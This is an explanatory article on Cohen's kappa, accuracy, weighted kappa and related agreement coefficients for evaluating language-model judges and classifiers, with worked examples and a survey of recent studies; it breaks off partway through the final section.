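# Cohen's kappa and accuracy in scoring language-model classification

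## What accuracy counts and why a second number is reported

Cohen's kappa measures how well two sets of category labels agree on the same items. It takes the share of items on which the labels match and corrects it for the matches expected by chance. The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for pairs of human raters. Researchers now also report it when they test how well a language model classifies text, usually next to accuracy, which is the same share without the correction. Models can rank differently on the two measures.

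A language model may sort text such as comments, clinical notes or news items into categories, or it may grade another model's writing, for example by marking an answer correct or a response unsafe. Here, *judge* means a model doing either task. To find out how good a judge is, researchers collect items that already have reference labels, usually from people, and compare the judge's labels with these *gold labels* one by one.

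The comparison is simplest when every item gets exactly one label from a fixed list, such as positive, negative or neutral for a review. Kappa in its original form fits only such single-label tasks. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, lists mutually exclusive categories among kappa's prerequisites. In a multi-label task, an item can carry several labels at once. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), for example, judges checked chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven criteria, and one reply could both validate a delusion and lack a referral. The researchers computed a kappa for each criterion, which turns one multi-label task into seven yes-or-no tasks.

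### Two judges and 1,000 responses

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of two judges that checked the same 1,000 model responses for safety violations. According to the gold labels, 83 of the responses are violations and 917 are not. The responses are proprietary, but the counts are enough to compute every measure relevant here.

| | Judge A: violation | Judge A: no violation | Judge B: violation | Judge B: no violation | Total |
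|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: violation | 63 | 20 | 47 | 36 | 83 |
| Gold label: no violation | 133 | 784 | 69 | 848 | 917 |
| Total | 196 | 804 | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

This table shows two confusion matrices side by side, one for each judge, which count responses by gold label and assigned label. Violations are treated as the positive class. Judge A therefore has 63 true positives (violations it flagged), 133 false positives (acceptable responses it flagged), 784 true negatives and 20 false negatives. Judge B has 47, 69, 848 and 36, in the same order. The totals along the edges, called marginals, show how often each label appears in the gold set and in each judge's output. The gold labels mark 83 of the 1,000 responses as violations, a prevalence of 8.3%. Both judges flag more responses than that, with 196 for Judge A and 116 for Judge B.

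Accuracy is the number of true positives plus true negatives, divided by the number of items. Judge A labels 847 of the 1,000 items correctly and Judge B 895, so their accuracies are 0.847 and 0.895. The same quantity is called observed agreement when neither set of labels is treated as the correct one. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) states that agreement with an annotator is accuracy if the annotator is assumed to be right.

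Three other measures each use only part of the matrix. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are violations. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it does not flag.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.847 | 0.321 | 0.759 | 0.855 |
| Judge B | 0.895 | 0.405 | 0.566 | 0.925 |
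| Never flags anything | 0.917 | undefined | 0 | 1 |

Judge A finds about three-quarters of the violations, and Judge B finds a little more than half. In 1,000 responses, B misses 16 more violations than A but raises 64 fewer false alarms. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so B comes out ahead by 48 responses. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much harm a missed violation does, which accuracy does not measure.

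The bottom row of the table describes a constant classifier, which gives every item the same label, in this case "no violation". It is right on all 917 acceptable responses and wrong on all 83 violations. Its accuracy of 0.917 is higher than either judge's, although it detects no violations and would give a violation rate of zero for any model.

One can see how this happens by writing accuracy as a weighted average:

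accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At a prevalence of 8.3%, accuracy gives specificity about eleven times as much weight as recall. The constant classifier therefore scores 0.917, with zero recall and perfect specificity. Compared with never flagging, each true positive adds one correct item and each false positive removes one, so a judge has higher accuracy than the constant classifier only if its precision is above one half. Judge A has 63 true positives and 133 false positives, a shortfall of 70 items, and Judge B has a shortfall of 22. Divided by the total number of items, these shortfalls equal the gaps between the judges' accuracies and 0.917.

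A test set with equal numbers of each class would remove most of this problem, since the constant classifier would then score 0.5. Collot and colleagues explain that evaluators seldom have such a set because they don't know the labels while assembling it, and rare behaviours are expensive to collect. Discarding items from the common class afterwards wastes gold labels that were paid for, while duplicating rare items distorts the data. Imbalance is a smaller problem for judges that pick the better of two responses, because the two possible answers come up about equally often.

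An accuracy figure means little without knowing what an uninformative judge would have scored on the same items. An accuracy of 0.895 is below what a constant label achieves on these 1,000 responses, but it would be far above what one achieves on an evenly split set. Chance correction is one way to build such a baseline into the number. It estimates the expected agreement, which is the share of matches that a stated model of chance would produce, and counts only the judge's agreement beyond that share.

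### From tornado forecasts to language-model judges

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts an 1884 dispute over the accuracy of tornado forecasts. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had published results for 2,803 experimental forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. He had predicted a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes had occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions.

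Gilbert subtracted the hits expected by chance. If 100 tornado predictions had fallen at random over the 2,803 occasions, about 1.8 of them would have coincided with a tornado. Removing these from the count of successes gave Finley's forecasts a score of 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure that November and got 0.523. Meteorologists still use a third, the Heidke skill score, which *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* equates with chance-corrected accuracy, and hence with kappa. For Finley's table it is about 0.36, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page on forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre. Everyone in the dispute could agree that 96.6% was misleading, but the replacement scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 on the same data because a correction for chance depends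 on how chance is defined.

Kappa came from content analysis, where people sort texts or interview answers into categories. They had no outcome to check the labels against, so they compared two coders to see whether both understood the categories in the same way. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, quotes William Scott's 1955 complaint that percentage agreement favours schemes with few categories. Two coders who label at random will agree on half the items if there are two equally likely categories, and on a third if there are three. Uneven categories also inflate agreement. If both coders put 95% of items in one category, random labelling yields 90.5% agreement, so an observed 90% is slightly worse than chance.

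Scott's coefficient corrected for this by using the coders' own labels to estimate how common each category was. Cohen extended the idea in 1960. According to Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) in *Beyond kappa*, Cohen assumed that two raters work independently and place each subject in one of several categories, which do not overlap and cover every case. He allowed the raters to use each category at different rates, whereas Scott had assumed the same rates for both. Neither rater's labels were treated as the standard for correcting the other's. The coefficient measured reliability, which Artstein and Poesio distinguish from truth because two observers may share a prejudice and agree perfectly while both are wrong.

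Kappa reached computational linguistics in the 1990s. In *Assessing Agreement on Classification Tasks* (1996), Carletta examined how discourse and dialogue researchers showed that their annotations were reliable. Carletta found them using four unrelated measures, none of which accounted for chance, and recommended kappa, which content analysts had already adopted. Artstein and Poesio report that kappa soon became the standard in the field. They also warn readers of the older papers that the coefficient Carletta recommended as kappa is really a descendant of Scott's.

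Carletta also considered the case where one of the coders is an expert. For subjective annotation, Carletta argued that "there are no real experts" and that comparing novices with a supposed expert mostly tests how clear the instructions are. Carletta made an exception for cases where a simplified scheme has to reproduce the results of a better and more expensive method. Kappa was still appropriate there, provided that one counted only agreements with the expert side. A language-model judge is in a fairly similar position, since people use it because human grading is slow and expensive. Kvalseth (1991), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, had already proposed an asymmetric version of kappa for cases where one observer serves as the standard.

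Machine learning mostly kept the symmetric version of kappa. *ALICE* (2024), a paper on agreement between classifiers, describes how researchers adapted Cohen's coefficient to the confusion matrix of true and predicted classes. The arithmetic stayed the same. Swapping the gold labels and the judge's labels turns false positives into false negatives and exchanges precision with recall, but leaves accuracy and kappa unchanged. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.cohen_kappa_score*, a function in the standard Python library scikit-learn, still describes its inputs as the labels of two annotators. A user who passes in gold labels and predictions gets a valid number, but has to interpret it as agreement with a reference, because the formula treats both inputs the same way.

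Some researchers object to using kappa to score classifiers. *The Prediction Advantage* (2017) describes this use as making "nature" one of the two raters, and calls the result problematic because nature and the classifier do not play symmetric roles. A classifier can exploit the class frequencies in its data, whereas neither of two human coders knows how often the other uses each category. Collot and colleagues likewise hold that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known.

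People who validate judges commonly report both raw agreement and kappa. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of how language models handle Korean neologisms, calls this the convention of the field. One of its appendices uses "accuracy" when the reference labels are known answers and "agreement" when they are a person's grades. The candidate judges have an accuracy of 96–97% on 566 items with known answers, and the chosen judge has an agreement of 81.3%, with a kappa of 0.72, on 150 judgments that a person also graded. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge matched one human reviewer on 89.5% of 200 grading decisions, with a kappa of 0.69. Two human reviewers matched each other on 94.5%, with a kappa of 0.82. The judge therefore disagreed with the reviewer 10.5% of the time, nearly twice the 5.5% rate between the two humans.

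*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median agreement with human experts of 0.83 across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10. The two groups of studies differ, so the difference between the medians does not measure the effect of correcting for chance agreement. The psychosis study preferred kappa to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because its researchers expected mostly negative labels and considered kappa robust to such imbalance. However, *Metric Hub* lists kappa as unstable on imbalanced data and recommends reporting percent agreement alongside it.

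The objection that the truth is already known also depends on the gold labels being correct. These labels usually come from people, who make mistakes and disagree. The two Brazilian reviewers, for example, disagreed on 5.5% of their decisions. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives a constructed example with two classifiers. The first is as accurate as a human rater on both classes, and the second is better on positive items but worse on negative ones. The first classifier scores higher than the second against the truth or a single rater, but lower against a panel of three raters.

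## How kappa subtracts chance agreement

Kappa is calculated from observed agreement and expected agreement. Observed agreement is 0.847 for Judge A and 0.895 for Judge B. Cohen's method calculates expected agreement from the marginals alone.

Judge A flags 19.6% of the responses, and 8.3% of the responses are violations. If A's flags had nothing to do with what the responses contain, a flag and a violation would coincide on 0.083 × 0.196 = 0.016 of the items. A leaves 80.4% of the responses unflagged and 91.7% are acceptable, so those two labels would coincide on 0.917 × 0.804 = 0.737 of the items. The sum, 0.754, is Judge A's expected agreement. The same rule covers any number of labels:

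expected agreement = sum over all labels of (label's share of the gold labels × label's share of the judge's labels)

For Judge B the sum is 0.083 × 0.116 + 0.917 × 0.884 = 0.820. B's baseline is higher than A's on the same 1,000 responses because B gives the common label more often.

Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.093 for A and 0.075 for B. These differences are hard to compare as they stand. A judge with a baseline of 0.754 can gain at most 0.246 over chance, and a judge with a baseline of 0.820 at most 0.180. Cohen therefore divided the gain by the largest possible gain:

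kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement at the chance level now scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

| | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Gain over chance | Largest possible gain | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.847 | 0.754 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.379 |
| Judge B | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.075 | 0.180 | 0.416 |
| Never flags anything | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |

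The constant classifier has the highest accuracy but the lowest kappa, because its accuracy equals its expected agreement. Judge B still scores higher than Judge A. A gains more matches over chance, about 93 to B's 75, but B's gain is a larger fraction of the matches available beyond chance. Kappa also describes errors, since 1 − kappa equals the observed errors divided by the errors expected by chance. Judge A makes 153 errors, 62% of the roughly 246 expected by chance, and Judge B makes 105, 58% of the roughly 180 expected.

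In an example from the scikit-learn documentation, two annotators label five items as negative, neutral or positive and agree on four, so observed agreement is 0.80. The first annotator labels two items negative, one neutral and two positive, and the second labels three negative, one neutral and one positive. Expected agreement is (2 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 25 = 0.36, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.6875.

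### What "chance" means in the formula

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each side assigned labels at the rates it actually used, but without regard to the item. For example, Judge A's 1,000 labels, including its 196 flags, could be shuffled and assigned to the responses at random. Averaged over many shuffles, about 16 flags would fall on violations and about 737 non-flags on acceptable responses, for a total of about 754 matches. Gilbert used the same multiplication, for tornadoes only, to estimate that 1.8 tornado forecasts were correct by chance.

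Expected agreement is calculated only from how often each rater uses each label, so it does not measure guessing. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, describe Cohen's correction as allowing for raters who guess when they are unsure, and many introductions explain it that way, but the formula contains no estimate of how often a rater was unsure. A judge that labelled all 1,000 responses correctly would flag 83 of them. Its expected agreement would be 0.083² + 0.917² = 0.848 even if it had never guessed, and its kappa would still be 1. Similarly, Judge A's expected agreement of 0.754 does not mean that 754 of its labels were lucky, because a confusion matrix does not show which matches were luck.

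The baseline also depends partly on how often the judge flags items, so two judges scored against the same gold labels can have different baselines. Other models of chance, such as Scott's, would give different baselines from these.

### Kappa with two labels

With two labels, kappa depends on only three quantities: the prevalence, p; the rate at which the judge flags responses, q; and Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic testing that Collot and colleagues recommend for choosing judges. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals the share of violations that the judge flags minus the share of acceptable responses that it flags. J is 0.759 − 0.145 = 0.614 for Judge A and 0.566 − 0.075 = 0.491 for Judge B. A judge that flags both classes at the same rate has a J of 0.

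The derivation is short. True positives make up p × sensitivity of all items, and chance would give pq. The flag rate is itself a mixture of the judge's behaviour on the two classes:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Substituting this for q in p × sensitivity − pq leaves p(1 − p)J, which is the surplus of true positives over chance. True negatives have the same surplus, because in a two-by-two table with fixed totals every extra true positive forces one extra true negative. The gain over chance is therefore 2p(1 − p)J. The largest possible gain, 1 − expected agreement, is the probability that two independent labels differ, which is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Together they give:

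kappa = 2p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, write the numerator in the equivalent form 2(TP × TN − FP × FN), where each cell is a share of all items. The formula gives 0.152 × 0.614 / 0.246 = 0.379 for Judge A and 0.152 × 0.491 / 0.180 = 0.416 for Judge B.

Judges tested on the same items have the same p, so their kappas can differ only through J and q. If a judge flags exactly as many items as the gold labels do, the denominator becomes 2p(1 − p) and kappa equals J. When fewer than half the items are violations, the denominator grows with q, so a better-than-chance judge gets a kappa below its J if it flags too many items and above its J if it flags too few. Judge A flags 2.4 times as many responses as there are violations, and its kappa is 62% of its J. Judge B flags 1.4 times as many as there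 are violations, and its kappa is 85% of its J, which gives it the higher kappa despite its lower J.

### Limits on the value

A judge can reach a kappa of 1 only if its marginals equal those of the gold labels, so neither judge could have done so with the number of flags it raised. Judge A flagged 196 responses and only 83 are violations, so at least 113 of its flags had to be wrong. If it had flagged all 83 violations, it would have had 83 true positives and 804 true negatives. Observed agreement would then be 0.887 and kappa would be (0.887 − 0.754) / 0.246, or about 0.54. At least 33 of Judge B's flags had to be wrong, which caps its observed agreement at 0.967 and its kappa at about 0.82.

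Dividing each kappa by its cap would reverse the order again, giving 0.70 for A and 0.51 for B. That may be reasonable when two human coders use different thresholds and neither is the standard. With gold labels, it would remove the penalty for Judge A's over-flagging, an error the score should count.

Kappa never falls below −1, and the scikit-learn documentation gives its range as −1 to 1. But it reaches −1 only when each side uses two labels equally often and the two sides disagree on every item, so kappa does not in general cover that full range, as Delgado and Tibau (2019) note in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*. Total disagreement over three equally common labels gives −0.5. With Judge A's marginals, the worst possible table has no true positives and 721 true negatives, and its kappa is −0.13. For Judge B the minimum is −0.11. So when the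 positive class is rare, a kappa slightly below zero can be close to the worst possible result.

With two labels, kappa has the same sign as J. A negative value means the judge flagged a larger share of the acceptable responses than of the violations. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but a strongly negative value is a good reason to check whether someone reversed the labels. If both sides give the same one label to every item, kappa is undefined because expected agreement is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0.

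### Weighted kappa for ordered grades

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike. That suits labels such as "billing" and "delivery", which have no order, but a grader who gives a 4 to an essay worth 5 has made a smaller error than one who gives it a 1. Cohen published a weighted version in 1968 that takes the distance into account. It builds on the error reading of kappa, with penalties in place of a simple count of errors:

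weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

The expected penalty comes from the same products of marginals as before. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) sets out the three usual choices of penalty side by side. On a scale with L grades, a mismatch between grades i and j costs:

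- 1, whatever the distance, which gives ordinary kappa;
- |i − j| / (L − 1) with linear weights;
- (i − j)² / (L − 1)² with quadratic weights.

The divisors cancel in the ratio, so only the relative penalties for errors matter. A two-grade miss counts twice as much as a one-grade miss under linear weights and four times as much under quadratic weights.

Suppose two judges, C and D, grade the same 30 answers from 1 to 3. Each grade appears ten times in the gold labels and ten times in each judge's grades, and each judge matches the gold grade on 18 answers. Judge C's 12 errors are all off by one grade, while Judge D's 12 are all off by two, because it gives a 3 to six answers with a gold grade of 1 and a 1 to six answers with a gold grade of 3.

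| | Exact matches | Unweighted kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 18 of 30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Judge D | 18 of 30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The squared distances expected by chance add up to 40 before division by the constant. Judge C's squared distances add up to 12, which gives a weighted kappa of 1 − 12/40 = 0.70. Judge D's add up to 48, which gives 1 − 48/40 = −0.20. Accuracy and plain kappa do not distinguish the two judges, but quadratic weights place Judge C well above chance and Judge D below it.

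### Quadratic weights in automated grading

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the usual measure of how well programs grade student writing. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) write in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that it has been the dominant measure for more than two decades. Much of the research uses the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) data, a set of student answers from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle that used QWK as its official metric.

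QWK behaves a good deal like a correlation. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, approximates it as

QWK ≈ r × 2s₁s₂ / [s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²]

where r is the correlation between the two sets of grades, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations and m₁ and m₂ their means. The second factor is 1 when the means and spreads agree, and it shrinks when a grader is too harsh, too lenient, or too reluctant to use the ends of the scale. In Uto's simulations the approximation was off by 0.005 on average.

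That expression does not include the share of exact matches, and QWK can differ greatly from it. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) lists an ASAP essay set with a scale from 2 to 24 where exact agreement is 29.2% and QWK is 0.721. For a set of short answers with a scale from 0 to 2, exact agreement is 78.3% and QWK is 0.686. The first result meets the common acceptance threshold for automated scoring, a QWK of 0.70, and the second does not.

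Much of this depends on the length of the scale. In a small example from Doewes and colleagues, two raters grade three essays. One gives the first two essays a 1 and a 2, and the other gives them a 2 and a 1. If both raters give the third essay a 3, QWK is 0.50. If both give it a 4, QWK is 0.78, although the disagreements are identical. The wider spread of grades raises the penalty expected by chance, so the same errors are a smaller fraction of it. Doewes and colleagues then trained scoring models on ASAP essays that two people had graded, using either the higher of the two grades or their sum as the target. On one essay set, QWK was 0.682 with the higher grade and 0.702 with the sum, which crossed the threshold. Unweighted kappa fell from 0.519 to 0.324, because exact matches are harder to get on a longer scale. Linearly weighted kappa changed less than either on most of the six essay sets.

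QWK also depends on where on the scale the matches lie. Doewes and colleagues took a table of grades from 0 to 3 and moved a block of 1,000 exact matches from a middle grade to one end, leaving every error where it was. QWK rose from 0.599 to 0.855 because expected agreement dropped from 0.895 to 0.710, while weighted observed agreement stayed at 0.958. When nearly all essays get the same grade, QWK can be low despite almost perfect agreement. In another of their examples, two raters differ on only four of 1,000 essays and have a QWK of about 0.49.

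Researchers who expect such bunching sometimes also report an uncorrected figure. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) adds the share of human and model grades that lie within one point of each other, because both sets of grades clustered around their averages. *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing, reports quadratic weighted agreement without subtracting chance. Albatarni and Elsayed found QWK unstable or misleading under some combinations of dataset size, class imbalance and score range, and favour variants of Gwet's AC2, which models chance agreement differently.

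*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out that the fixed quadratic penalty in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) need not reflect what the grades in a rubric mean. If 2 is a fail and 3 is a pass, confusing them may do more harm than confusing 3 with 5, yet the penalty is a quarter as large. A high QWK also does not establish that a program grades for the right reasons. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) found that scoring models largely kept their scores after researchers altered up to 25% of a response.

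Uto shows that agreement between human raters is too low to serve as a ceiling for these values. If the gold grade is the average of two people's grades and their errors are independent, averaging cancels part of the error, so a program can agree with the average better than the two people agree with each other. On the ASAP essays, human raters have a mean QWK of 0.754 with one another. A program as error-prone as a single rater would reach about 0.805 against the averaged grades, and one that always gave the true score would reach 0.926. A program can therefore exceed human–human QWK and still be a slightly worse grader than a person. If the raters share a bias, averaging does not remove it, and the true ceiling may be lower than Uto's estimate.

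Kappa values for language models cover almost the whole scale from 0 to 1. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, most of them using GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. QWK, recorded for 38 of the studies, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), the best of four models reached a weighted kappa of 0.886 against the consensus of human graders on 1,200 answers. Its correlation with them was almost the same, at 0.888, which is consistent with the model being neither harsher nor more lenient than the humans. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found QWK values between −0.04 and 0.02 for university essays.

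Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, looked for the causes of such differences in 890 QWK results, all on the same ten short-answer questions for schoolchildren. Models agreed less with human graders on questions about reading than on questions about science. They did not do detectably better or worse on questions that human graders scored more consistently. Hardy also noticed that nearly all other papers using these data left out QWK or some of the ten questions, and suspects that they were hiding poor results, which would make published values too favourable.

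High agreement among several models is weak evidence that any of them is right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges that graded answers against rubrics. The four judges in one group agreed more with one another than with the gold labels in every comparison. Their mean quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 between judges and from 0.18 to 0.53 with the gold labels.

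## Why kappa can be low when accuracy is high

Suppose a judge flags 90% of violations and passes 90% of acceptable responses. Accuracy is a weighted average of these two rates, so it stays at 0.90 whatever the prevalence. Kappa does not. For 1,000 responses the results are:

| Prevalence | Accuracy | True positives | False positives | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 450 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
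| 30% | 0.90 | 270 | 70 | 0.564 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 90 | 90 | 0.756 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 45 | 95 | 0.824 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 9 | 99 | 0.884 | 0.14 |

The judge makes 100 errors in every row. Random labelling at the same rates would produce 500 errors when the classes are evenly split, but only 116 when 1% of the responses are violations. Kappa is one minus the ratio of observed to expected errors, so it falls from 1 − 100/500 = 0.80 to 1 − 100/116 = 0.14. The share of flags that are correct also falls, from nine in ten to one in twelve.

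*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) reports this drop in a real classifier, a small language model trained to decide from titles and abstracts which studies belonged in a literature review. On a test set of 56 abstracts, 30% of which a human had included, its kappa was 0.875. On the other 8,277 studies, of which the human had included 34, kappa was 0.045, although accuracy was still 86.4%. Part of the drop occurred because the model classified these studies less well, with specificity falling from 95% to 86% and sensitivity from 94% to 91%. At those lower rates, kappa would still have been about 0.73 if the prevalence of included studies had been 30%, as in the test set. The rest of the drop, from 0.73 to 0.045, is due only to the lower prevalence.

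The model was still useful. It flagged about 1,150 studies, including 31 of the 34 that belonged in the review. A reviewer who read only the flagged abstracts would skip 86% of the total and miss three relevant studies.

Prevalence can also change which of two judges has the higher kappa. If Judge A and Judge B kept their sensitivity and specificity on other sets of responses, their kappas would be equal at a prevalence of about 14.5%. Below that, B's kappa is higher, as it is on the actual 1,000 responses. Above it, A's is higher, so adding enough violations to the test set can reverse the ranking. On an evenly split set, kappa equals Youden's J, which is higher for A.

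### The two paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti gave the problem its usual name in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990), which described two paradoxes. The first, shown in the table above, is that kappa can be low despite high observed agreement when one label dominates. The second is that, for the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters use the labels at different rates than when they use them at similar rates. This seems to reward raters for disagreeing about how common each label is. Both effects appear in four tables of 100 items each.

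| Both yes | Only first rater yes | Only second rater yes | Both no | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The top two rows have the same number of matches, but "yes" dominates in the row with the lower kappa. In both of the bottom two rows, the first rater says yes to 60 items, while the second says yes to 70 in one and 30 in the other. Raters who lean in opposite directions match less often by chance, so the same 60 matches give a higher kappa.

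Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin separated the two effects in *Bias, prevalence and kappa* (1993). With two labels they needed only two quantities besides observed agreement:

- the prevalence index, PI, is the share of items that both sides label positive minus the share that both label negative;
- the bias index, BI, is the difference between the two sides' shares of positive labels.

Kappa then follows exactly:

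kappa = (2 × observed agreement − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

If the prevalence and bias indices are both zero, the right-hand side is 2 × observed agreement − 1, which Byrt and colleagues called the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). Judge A's PABAK is 0.694. Including its prevalence index of 0.063 − 0.784 = −0.721 lowers the value to 0.363, and including its bias index of 0.113 raises it to 0.379, which is A's kappa. Judge B's PABAK is 0.790. Including its prevalence index lowers the value to 0.414, and including its bias index gives a kappa of 0.416. For both judges, prevalence accounts for nearly all of the difference between PABAK and kappa.

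A judge can't raise its kappa by flagging too much, at least when violations are rare and the gold labels are fixed, even though BI² has a plus sign in the formula. The bias paradox compares tables with the same numbers of joint positives and joint negatives. Turning a miss into a false alarm while keeping those numbers would require changing an item's gold label. With fixed gold labels, each extra false alarm replaces a true negative, which lowers kappa. The bias paradox therefore matters mainly for pairs of human coders, while the first paradox matters for nearly everyone who validates a judge.

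Byrt and colleagues considered it misleading to compare studies on kappa alone and recommended reporting indicators of prevalence and bias next to it. They did not propose dropping kappa, but researchers have since used PABAK as a replacement for it.

### Other models of chance

Kappa's rivals for unordered labels mostly use the same formula and differ in how they calculate expected agreement.

**Scott's pi**, the coefficient that Cohen modified, averages the two sets of marginals into one shared distribution. For Judge A the average share of flags is (0.083 + 0.196)/2 = 0.1395, and expected agreement is 0.1395² + 0.8605² = 0.760. With two labels, removing only the bias term from kappa gives pi, so Judge A's pi is the 0.363 above. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same shared distribution with a small-sample correction, which is negligible for 1,000 items. It also handles missing labels, ordered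 scales and more than two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, to panels of raters.

**Bennett's S**, from 1954, assumes that every label is equally likely by chance. Expected agreement is then one half for two labels, whatever the data look like, and S is identical to PABAK. (With more labels it is lower, so S corrects for the length of the label list.)

Kilem Gwet based **AC1** on the assumption that raters know the answer for most items and guess only on the hard ones, choosing each label with equal probability. With two labels, half of the guesses then agree. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the labels are spread. If π is the average share of positive labels, the estimated share of guessing is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the labels are evenly split and 0 when every rating has the same label. Expected agreement is half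 of that, 2π(1 − π).

For Judge A the estimated share of guessing is 0.48, so expected agreement is 0.24 and AC1 is (0.847 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) = 0.80. The full set of results for the running example is:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 | 0 |
| Scott's pi, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.363 | 0.414 | −0.043 |
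| S, PABAK | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.834 |
| AC1 | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.910 |

The classifier that never flags anything scores highest on both PABAK and AC1, but its kappa is 0. PABAK is a linear rescaling of accuracy, so it always ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy does.

With two labels, the expected agreement Gwet uses in AC1 and Scott's expected agreement add up to exactly 1. As one label becomes more common, Scott's rises towards 1 and Gwet's falls towards 0, so AC1 subtracts almost nothing for guessing. Its formula puts the share of guessing at 16% for the constant classifier and 48% for Judge A. The constant classifier therefore gets the smallest deduction for guessing, even though it ignores the responses.

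Researchers often recommend AC1 because it depends less on prevalence than kappa does. That is true for the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, but AC1 still rises as violations become rarer, while kappa falls. AC1 is 0.80 when half of the responses are violations, 0.87 at 10% and 0.89 at 1%. Yamoah and colleagues describe AC1's chance term as independent of the marginals, which is true of S but not of AC1. On their 8,277 studies, PABAK was 0.728 and AC1 was 0.843, but the two would have been equal if AC1 did not depend on the marginals. A rule that excluded every study would have had a PABAK of 0.992 and an AC1 of 0.996 on the same data, while finding none of the 34 relevant studies.

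### High agreement and near-zero coefficients in recent studies

Labels are often skewed when language models do the judging, and papers from 2025 and 2026 contain many pairs of high accuracy and low kappa that look contradictory. The papers explain these pairs in different ways. In several cases, the published figures are precise enough to recover the counts used to calculate them.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee*, had three small language models label chatbot answers to medical questions. The labels recorded whether an answer advised the patient to manage symptoms at home, to see a doctor, or to get a test or a specialist's opinion. There were no gold labels, so the researchers compared the models with one another. Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.58% of the labels for tests and specialists, with a kappa of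 0.000. They agreed on 31.08% of the labels for managing at home, and kappa was again 0.000. Llama labeled nearly every answer as advising home management, and all three models labeled hardly any as recommending tests or specialists. When a model gives almost every answer the same label, its kappa with any other model is near zero, and its raw agreement depends on how often the other model uses that label.

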